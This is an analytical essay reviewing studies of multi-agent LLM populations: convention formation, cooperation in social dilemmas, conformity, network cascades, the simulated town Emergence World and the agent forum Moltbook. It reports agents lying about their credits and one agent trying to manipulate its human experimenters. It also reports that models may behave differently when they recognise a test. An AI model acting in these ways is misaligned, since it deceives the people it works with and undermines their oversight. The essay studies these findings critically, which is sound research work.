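Suppose many of the city's commuters let AI assistants book their trains, and the transport authority wants to know whether the assistants will all rush to buy the same cheap seats. A researcher puts 500 booking assistants in a simulated ticket market. She doesn't need to compare them with people, because she is studying the assistants themselves. An agent simulating a nurse would be unrealistic if it bought a ticket the instant it went on sale, but a booking assistant that does so may be behaving exactly as deployed ones will.

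She does need a reason to think her 500 assistants resemble the ones commuters will use. She may run copies of one small model, while commuters use several larger ones. She may tell each assistant to maximise points, while a commuter asks to get to work by nine without spending much. The assistants in her market may gain nothing by waiting, or lose nothing by failing, because no one's money or job is at stake.

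*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers who experiment on groups of agents should state which other systems they expect the results to apply to. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard to judge. Language-model agents enter a group with social habits learned in training, and the group's situation affects which of those habits appear. Testing an agent alone can therefore miss how it will behave in a group, and results from one kind of group may not apply to another.

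### How 24 agents agree on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). They explicitly did not treat the agents as stand-ins for people. Their agents played the naming game, in which players try to choose the same name as a partner. At each step, the software paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters. The prompt never mentioned a group, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

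Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early encounters failed. Several letters were popular for a while, then one became dominant. Groups reached agreement with all four models tested, and within 15 rounds with three of them. A round is as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

In a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time if its first encounter was a match and switched 97.3% of the time if it was a mismatch. If both agents in a mismatched pair switch, they only swap letters, and the group is no closer to agreement. Progress therefore has to come from longer memories, as agents build up histories in which one letter has usually worked and become less likely to switch from it.

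### A preference that appears only after some histories

A group's choice sometimes reflects its members' individual preferences. When agents could pick any letter of the alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents already strongly preferred it. But when the options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents had no detectable preference in their first encounter, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By the third encounter they chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups went on to favour it.

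The cause was how agents responded to particular histories. Agents that first played M against a partner's Q, then Q against another partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. If the two letters were interchangeable, agents with the mirror-image history would have chosen Q just as often, but they did so only 45.1% of the time. The preference for M was therefore already present in the model, but the experiment's test for bias didn't reveal it because it covered only the first move, when an agent's memory is empty.

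In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured how an agent responds to every possible history. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are 1,365 histories, few enough to put in a table. The researchers could then simulate large groups by looking up each agent's probabilities instead of calling the model. In checks, the simulations closely matched groups of real agents.

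The experiments tested 11 pairs of words on four models. Interaction between agents could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. For "her" and "his", agents on all four models started with nearly the same tendencies, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

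In a small group, chance events early on can lead the agents to agree on either word. Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words and around 10,000 for another. A developer who sees a mild tendency toward one word in a test of 24 agents could therefore deploy 10,000 and get the same word every time.

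### Overturning an established name

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always played the other letter. If there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched. In comparable experiments with people, the required share is about 25%. Among the agents, it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Groups gave up the less favoured letter more easily than the one they naturally favoured, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter with no committed agents present.

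The percentages are only roughly comparable, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five and had a different amount of time to switch. But the spread is too wide for these differences to explain fully. It matters for security because someone who wants to change the habits of a group of deployed agents may need to control very few of them, and can't tell how few from experiments with people or with another model.

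### Social dilemmas with up to 256 agents

Everyone gains from agreement in the naming game, but in a social dilemma each agent does better by acting selfishly, even though all are worse off if everyone does. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three social dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to be, for example, altruistic or selfish, and asked it to describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program. The programs played the games, so large groups took little compute to run. The setup resembles a person giving an assistant a general aim and leaving it to act, although these agents could not talk to one another or revise their programs.

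In the public goods game, each agent gets one point each round and either keeps or contributes it. The contributions are doubled and divided equally among all agents. If everyone contributes, each agent ends up with two points, and if no one does, each has one. But a contributor gets back only half a point from its own contribution in a group of four, and only about 0.03 points in a group of 64.

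The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of other users whose assistants had scored better. The table shows the results. Welfare is the group's total score, scaled from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Cooperative instructions, groups of 4 | Cooperative instructions, groups of 64 |
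|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster that strikes unless half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource that can run out | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The games' payoffs partly explain why cooperation collapses in large groups. In the public goods game, an agent loses half a point by contributing in a group of four and nearly a whole point in a group of 64. Cooperation would therefore be at risk in any large group of humans or AI agents who copy their successful members.

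A developer can't infer from a model's behavior in one dilemma how it will behave in another. When every agent was told to be selfish, Gemini's strategies still produced good results in the public goods game, while GPT's produced nearly the worst possible. But in the shared-resource game with 64 agents, Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the best total, even when every agent was told to cooperate.

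Unlike the game in which Downes and colleagues found no free riders, these games rewarded selfishness, and half of the instructions were to act selfishly. Neither experiment shows how often an assistant given an ordinary request, such as booking a cheap ticket, would take more than its share. Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk, not forecasts.

### An economy with predictions fixed in advance

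For *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published the predictions and the criteria they had to meet before running the experiments. This guards against finding a pattern afterwards and presenting it as a prediction, which is easy to do after running many simulations. The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than most used in this field, and the whole project cost $138.76.

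In the first part, agents bet on the outcome of three coin flips after receiving different clues. The theory predicts that if one agent knows more than another, its wealth grows faster by exactly the difference in their information. The difference in growth rates matched the difference in information to within 0.046 nats, and the permitted error was 0.05. (A nat is a unit of information, and the result of one fair coin flip provides 0.69 nats.) The equation must hold for any agents that correctly turn clues into probabilities, so the test mainly shows that the model does this reliably.

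In a live market of 40 rounds, three agents saw the same coin through sensors with error rates of 0%, 10% and 25%. The agent with the perfect sensor ended up with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. A related prediction was that two agents with identical information would finish equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. They bet everything they had, so a single difference between their bets could permanently bankrupt one of them.

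The second part tested whether a group responds smoothly to incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position carried a bonus for doing what the designer wanted, and another offered the highest competing reward. Agents also received a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Under the theory's assumptions, the agents would stay spread out and their average position would shift gradually as the rewards changed.

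The agents crowded together in all 72 runs, so they were never spread out enough to test the theory in any of the nine conditions. In the three conditions where the bonus exceeded the competing reward, all 20 agents chose the designer's position in every run. With a bonus of 6 and a competing reward of 8.4, seven groups gathered at or near the competing reward and one chose the designer's position, although the conditions were identical.

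Qian suggests that an intervention on such a group either switches the group's position or has no effect. In an exploratory comparison, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no useful effect, while lowering the setting that controlled the competing reward by the same 0.5 moved all eight groups to the designer's position. But the second change cut the competing reward from 8.4 to 2.4, so the two changes in reward were far from equal. The agents could also see a table of the payoffs, and a capable agent with such a table will usually pick the largest one. Deployed agents, whose rewards are vaguer and differ from owner to owner, may respond more gradually.

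### Predicting a group from one agent

Researchers can put an agent in exactly the same situation hundreds of times and record how often it makes each choice, which they can't do with a person. If they know how one agent responds to the others, they may be able to calculate what the group will do.

Suppose each booking assistant holds one of two opinions about which ticket site is better. In every round, all the assistants see what share *x* of the group favours the first site, and each then favours it with probability

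f(*x*) = *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²).

In a large group, this probability is also the share that will favour the site in the next round. The function squares the odds each round. If 40% favour the site at the start (odds of 2 to 3), the share falls to 30.8% (4 to 9) and then 16.5% (16 to 81). If 60% favour it, the share rises to 69.2% and then 83.5%. Any lead grows until the group is nearly unanimous, and an even split is the tipping point.

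Chance matters more in a small group. If four of ten assistants favour the first site, each of the ten has a 30.8% chance of favouring it in the next round. There is about a 5% chance that six or more will, which would turn the minority into a majority. If 400 of 1,000 assistants favour it, such a reversal is practically impossible.

Real agents can also lean towards one opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured responses for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. Nearly all of them fitted one curve:

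P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead over the second, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning, expressed as an equivalent lead. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, the group can get stuck on either opinion. With β = 2, which roughly matches the invented function's steepness near an even split, a majority can persist despite an opposing leaning equivalent to a lead of up to about 27 percentage points.

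Experiments with groups of 50 agents matched the calculation. Starting from an even split, agents running on Gemma 3 27B consistently came to support gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. When 90% of the agents started out favoring classification by biological sex, nearly every group kept that position. In another test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back after those agents were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the model favored renewables so strongly that every group ended up supporting them.

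De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This meaning is narrower than usual because it doesn't imply harm. For example, a group could count as misaligned for settling on dogs instead of cats. The agents saw only a list of names and opinions, without reasons, and had no memory or task. The experiment shows that conformity can outweigh a model's leaning, but it doesn't show that this would happen when an agent has evidence or instructions from its owner.

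### Where the predictions fail

In the invented example, every assistant sees the whole group. On a social network, each one sees only the accounts it follows. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, a study from November 2026, simulated political posts spreading among 1,000 agents. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a post and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more contacts shared the post, so the probabilities accumulated. For example, if an agent would share with probability 10% after one contact, 20% after two and 30% after three, the chance that it has shared by then is

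1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%.

The researchers asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number of shares. The fraction of contacts sharing a post was not enough to predict whether the agent would share it. The agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

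Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were therefore often badly wrong. In one test, the researchers applied the response measured for the agent with the most contacts to every agent. Expressed as a fraction of contacts, this response led them to predict that even the smallest start would set off a huge cascade; expressed as a number of contacts, it led them to predict that posts would hardly spread. Predictions that used the full measurements closely matched the simulated cascades, including the point at which a post suddenly began to spread widely.

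That success was to be expected, because these agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. The measurements covered everything they could respond to, which took about two million queries per post. An agent with a memory, a persona or messages to read can respond to far more situations than anyone could measure one by one. The study also used only one small model, one prompt and four posts.

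The wording of the post mattered too. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent passed on a statement supporting gun ownership 82% of the time, but passed on each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. A measurement made with one message may be useless for another. Results may also not carry over to larger groups, since *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that a given model stops reaching agreement once the group exceeds a critical size.

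*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that far fewer committed agents can overturn a convention if they occupy the best-connected positions in the network, an effect that a count of hostile agents would not show.

Counting opinions also leaves out the arguments for them. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), El, Paeng and colleagues had groups of 32 agents exchange short messages about mathematics problems and political statements, giving reasons for their opinions. Unlike the majorities in the invented example, clear majorities sometimes weakened or lost. On mathematics problems, wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one. On political statements, groups often drifted toward the political right.

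El and colleagues could still predict much of this from the agents' initial opinions, even for new questions and new networks. However, they fitted their model to thousands of interacting groups rather than testing agents individually, and they had to give agents with the correct answer more influence. A forecaster can't identify those agents without knowing the answer. Near a tipping point, as in Qian's experiment, even a perfect model of each agent may give only the probability of each outcome.

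### When a model recognises the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents in the naming game may have been repeating their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. The PIMMUR auditors found that such recognition is common in this field. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last matching name, which makes later matches more likely.

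In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models thought they were facing a single partner. If every agent had locked in its first successful letter, different pairs would have locked in different letters and the group would never have agreed. An agent can't work out whether to choose Q or M just by recognising the game. Recognition also doesn't explain why models favour different letters, or why a group that has already agreed would follow a committed minority. The rule in the code treats all names alike, so it can't explain these results either.

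The reply is convincing about the group preferences and the reversals but weaker on agreement itself, a familiar result that a model could have learned to expect. The authors acknowledge that recognition can spoil other experiments. In their informal trials of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, most models described their responses as following the published research.

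This matters more when the agents stand in for people than when the claim is about AI. An agent that acts out a textbook result provides no new evidence about people. But deployed agents are trained on the same textbooks, so a booking assistant that recognises a coordination problem among other assistants may apply the same lesson. Similarly, economics students are more likely than other people to reach the outcome that theory predicts in such games.

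This defence works only if deployed agents recognise the situation about as often as tested agents do and respond in the same way. A prompt that lists two players, two letters and a payoff of 100 points looks more like a textbook exercise than a queue of booking requests does. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The transport researcher could check for this by giving the assistants the same dilemma twice, first as an abstract game and then as an ordinary booking job with realistic messages and tools. If they hoard cheap seats only in the abstract game, the result is probably weak evidence of how they behave in deployment. If they hoard in both, she can compare their behavior in the booking job with the booking logs of assistants already in use.

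## Long-running worlds and social networks of AI agents

The experiments on conventions and cooperation give agents a few choices and usually last dozens of rounds. Deployed agents may run for months, with many tools and alongside other agents their owners know nothing about. Researchers can study such groups by building a simulated town and leaving agents in it for weeks, or by watching agents that people have already released onto a social network. The best-known examples from 2026 are the town Emergence World and the network Moltbook.

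### Five towns run by different models

Emergence World comes from Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five copies of the same town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The town has over 40 places, New York's weather, live news and more than 120 tools that agents can use to vote, publish blog posts or set fire to buildings. Each agent has a job, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships.

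An agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also receive credits as a gift or steal them. If 70% of the agents agree, they can change the town's constitution, create a new tool or remove a member.

The figures below come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and from the company's charts reproduced in Tyl's *Five Worlds, Five Fates* (2026). The crimes are mainly punches, thefts and arson.

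| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Votes cast | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 161 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 35 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 178 | 59 | 63% |

The GPT-5 Mini agents hardly harmed anyone but failed to do what they needed to survive. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, which immediately hit back. Within about an hour, the agents were stealing credits. Claude's agents spent their first day passing laws, including a tax on inaction.

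Claude's 98% is the share of votes in favour, though Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* mistakes it for the share of proposals that passed. The company reads the figure as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting rules may hide some dissent. A proposal passes automatically once seven of the ten agents support it, and the proposer counts as one, so six other votes are enough. Claude's agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting seems to have ended in most cases before the last three agents took part, and those agents may have had objections.

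An absence of crime didn't mean that the agents were honest. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception and checked what it flagged against the town's records. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town, 12 in the mixed town, 5 in the Gemini town and 4 in the Grok town. Typically, an agent begged for a credit because it had none left, while the records showed that it did. The ranking is shaky because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five cases, and the Claude town's 29 flags came from only about six episodes. (Eleven of the 29 concerned experiments in deception that the agents had openly declared, so the researchers set them aside.)

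### What the instructions invited

The agents' instructions forbid violence but also make it attractive. Every agent must maintain its "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's job is to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme crime that only a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos" should commit. Akkil and colleagues included the destructive tools to create moral dilemmas. The PIMMUR auditors would probably consider some of this wording steering.

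All five towns had the same instructions, so the wording alone can't explain why Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes and Claude's committed none. Claude's agents may have given more weight to the prohibition in those instructions, and Gemini's to the invitation. That would be a real difference between the models, but an employer couldn't infer from it which model would do damage in an office where nobody had suggested doing any.

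The instructions also make some of the stranger stories less surprising. An agent called Mira had the job of running social experiments and influencing how others behave, and its prompt included a promise of secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond". Emergence AI reports that Mira began testing whether its posts on the town billboard could manipulate the humans running the experiment, and presents this as behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed.

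According to the company, Mira also cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Tyl places this in the Gemini town, but all ten agents there survived in the published run. It more likely happened in the mixed town, where Mira also ran on Gemini, or in a run the company did not publish. The vote is unusual, but Mira's description of it in its diary as an act of agency is weak evidence about the cause, because language models are trained on many stories in which a character chooses to die.

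### Claude agents in the mixed town

The company's most important claim is that safe agents can learn bad habits from others. It reports that Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own town but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that safety depends on the whole population, not only on the model.

The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade, which ran on Claude. Flora, a Gemini agent that had also burned the library twice, burned Kade's home. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. Kade may have absorbed the town's norms, or it may have retaliated against an attacker, which it had no reason to do in a town without arson. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by burning down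 a Claude agent's home in an otherwise peaceful town.

Grok's agents showed the opposite pattern, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, although elsewhere they describe the mixed town's majority as highly violent. A simpler possibility is that fights did not escalate because only three of the mixed town's ten agents were Grok's, leaving them with fewer neighbours who would hit back.

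Agents running on the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town. Two of its three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the researchers' breakdown. Violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and 3.1% of Mira's. The third, Anchor, had the job of provoking conflict, but violations made up only 0.6% of its actions. A single rate for Gemini would obscure the thirteenfold difference between Flora and Anchor, which must come from their roles, their histories or chance.

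### One published run of each town

Emergence AI ran each town several times and published one run that it considered representative. It reports that the overall outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied, but not how many runs there were or how much they varied. The number matters. If a town ends the same way in every one of *n* independent runs, the chance of a different ending could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

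1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

That is 63% after three runs, 45% after five and 26% after ten. The ten interacting agents in a town still count as one observation.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The company reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown gives 237. The paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. It also says the mixed town had the highest participation in votes, but the company's charts show Claude's agents casting nearly twice as many votes. The contrast between no crimes and hundreds holds despite these discrepancies, but they are a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

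The paper describes the first week as enough to show where each town was heading, and suggests that early monitoring could predict trouble. But each of the five towns ran a different line-up of models, so the results can't show whether the first week's events predict anything beyond what the choice of models already does. Testing that would require several towns that run the same models but end differently.

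A long run can still reveal things that a short one can't. In the mixed town, agents proposed creating a new member called Lux. The town hall's administrator, a language model that works behind the scenes, marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a welcome letter. Akkil and colleagues list Lux among the agents' falsehoods, but an official record supported what the agents said. False statements spread through task-solving teams in a similar way, except that here nothing forced anyone to discover the mistake.

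Emergence AI concludes that training cannot reliably constrain such agents and recommends formally verified safety architectures, in which software blocks an action unless it meets conditions that a machine can check. Gizmodo points out that the company sells such architectures. The recommendation, which resembles the limit on refunds that protected the dental practice, still deserves consideration, but none of the five towns tested it. A sixth town, identical to Gemini's except for a lock on the arson tool, would have shown whether the agents stopped doing harm or found other ways to do it.

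The models are another limitation. Akkil and colleagues chose them partly for their low cost and warn against treating the results as a ranking of companies. They describe the four as matched by cost, but Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest line, so Claude may have had an advantage. Emergence AI's project page, *Emergence World*, announces a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, but the company does not appear to have published results from it.

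### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, but people may read it. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an agent work on its owner's computer. Within days, posts in which agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion or turned against humanity drew worldwide attention. Unlike the residents of Emergence World, these agents belonged to real people, and some had access to their owners' files and messages.

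In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo and Garcia analysed about 369,000 posts and 3 million comments from some 46,000 active agents. As with people online, a few accounts and posts received most of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time in a similar pattern. However, upvotes did not grow in proportion to the size of a discussion, whereas they tend to on human forums.

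Holtz, in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), studied Moltbook's first three and a half days and also found a few very active accounts and short chains of contacts linking the agents. But the agents conversed very little. Of 115,031 comments, 93.5% received no reply, and more than a third of all messages were exact copies of messages that had circulated on the site. Only about a fifth of the links between agents ran in both directions.

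These findings are compatible because De Marzo and Garcia measured how attention was distributed, while Holtz measured whether agents responded to one another. A post with 500 comments is very popular even if none of the 500 agents who commented responded to another. An uneven distribution can also easily arise without social interaction, since a forum that puts popular posts at the top of the page makes them more popular regardless of who is reading.

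*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, tested whether agents change one another. They found that individual agents barely adapted to those they interacted with, and that no account kept a lasting influence over the rest. This is a better test of whether Moltbook is a society than the shape of its popularity curve. The findings also fit poorly with the idea that agents readily pick up their neighbours' norms, although a Moltbook agent, unlike Kade faced with a fire, could ignore a stranger's post without consequence.

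### Who wrote the posts

An agent's owner can tell it to start a religion, or write a post for it to publish. The security company Wiz found that anyone could also pose as an agent and post to Moltbook with a simple command. An exposed database showed about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so the number of accounts was a poor measure of the number of independent participants.

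In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour by looking at the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while an owner who steps in will make the timing less regular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Li classified posting patterns with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a value above 1 as human-influenced.

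If an agent posts exactly every four hours, the gaps between its posts are all equal and its coefficient of variation is 0. Another agent might post four times in 40 minutes each evening, while its owner is at the keyboard, with gaps of 10, 10 and 20 minutes and then one of 23 hours and 20 minutes. Its gaps would average six hours with a standard deviation of about ten hours, so its coefficient would be about 1.7.

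By this measure, 15.3% of the active agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the remaining 30% or so fell in between. Li also traced six viral episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. When the platform came back after a 44-hour shutdown, the accounts with irregular timing tended to return first. This supports the method, since an attentive owner will reconnect an agent sooner.

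The percentages are estimates based on how regularly accounts posted, and they do not show who decided what the posts said. An agent on a laptop that sleeps at night might post every day at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. The gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of 0.58, so it falls outside the autonomous group even though nobody has intervened. A more serious error occurs when an owner tells an agent once to preach a new religion and then leaves it alone. If the agent posts regularly, it counts as autonomous even though the owner chose its message. The method is therefore better at casting doubt on claims of spontaneous behaviour than at confirming them.

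Human influence also affects the statistical studies. Li found that four accounts, apparently run together, had produced about a third of all the comments in the data until the platform intervened. An analyst who treated these accounts as independent agents would have mistaken one operator's program for a general pattern in how AI agents socialize.

### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a similar, earlier network that opened in 2023. A user describes a character, and the platform's software runs it and generates its posts. This makes it harder for people to write posts themselves than it was on Moltbook, where each owner controlled their agent's software.

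*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared over 65,000 Chirper.ai agents and their 7.7 million posts with about 117,000 people on the social network Mastodon. It examined posting habits, abusive content and network structure. The human baseline is useful, but it doesn't remove the influence of the users who created the agents. An earlier study by He, Wallis and Rathje found that Chirper.ai's agents tended to connect with others that used the same language and wrote about similar things. Users chose many of those languages and interests when they described their characters, so part of the pattern may reflect their choices.

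### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

In a simulated town, the researcher knows every prompt, model and tool, and can change one of them and rerun the simulation. But the agents' deaths and credits are fictional, and an agent may treat a town with a "Victory Arch" as a game. On a live platform, the agents have real owners and sometimes access to real systems, but an observer usually can't see the model, the instructions or the private conversation that led to a post.

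| Claim | Emergence World | Moltbook and Chirper.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Models differ greatly under the same rules | Good support, for one town design and older models | Little, since observers rarely know which model wrote a post |
| Agents adopt their neighbours' bad habits | A suggestive case of retaliation | Weak evidence against, from agents that barely adapted |
| Many agents can be active together with little real exchange | None, since ten agents in a town are too few | Good support from Moltbook's first days |
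| Agents develop religions or hostility on their own | Little, because the prompts encourage drama | Little, because owners may have asked for it |
| Deployed agents will do harm at a particular rate | None | None without the owners' instructions and a record of what the agents did elsewhere |

Each kind of study could fill some of the other's gaps. A researcher who wants to know why Moltbook's agents seldom answered one another could build a copy of the forum where humans can't post. If comments still went unanswered, the owners would not be the main cause, and she could test whether the agents never saw the replies. A live platform could ask owners to share their agents' instructions, much as the organisers of the California village knew whom each agent represented. Instructions from a few hundred volunteers would be enough to show how often agents that post on a regular schedule choose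 their own subjects.
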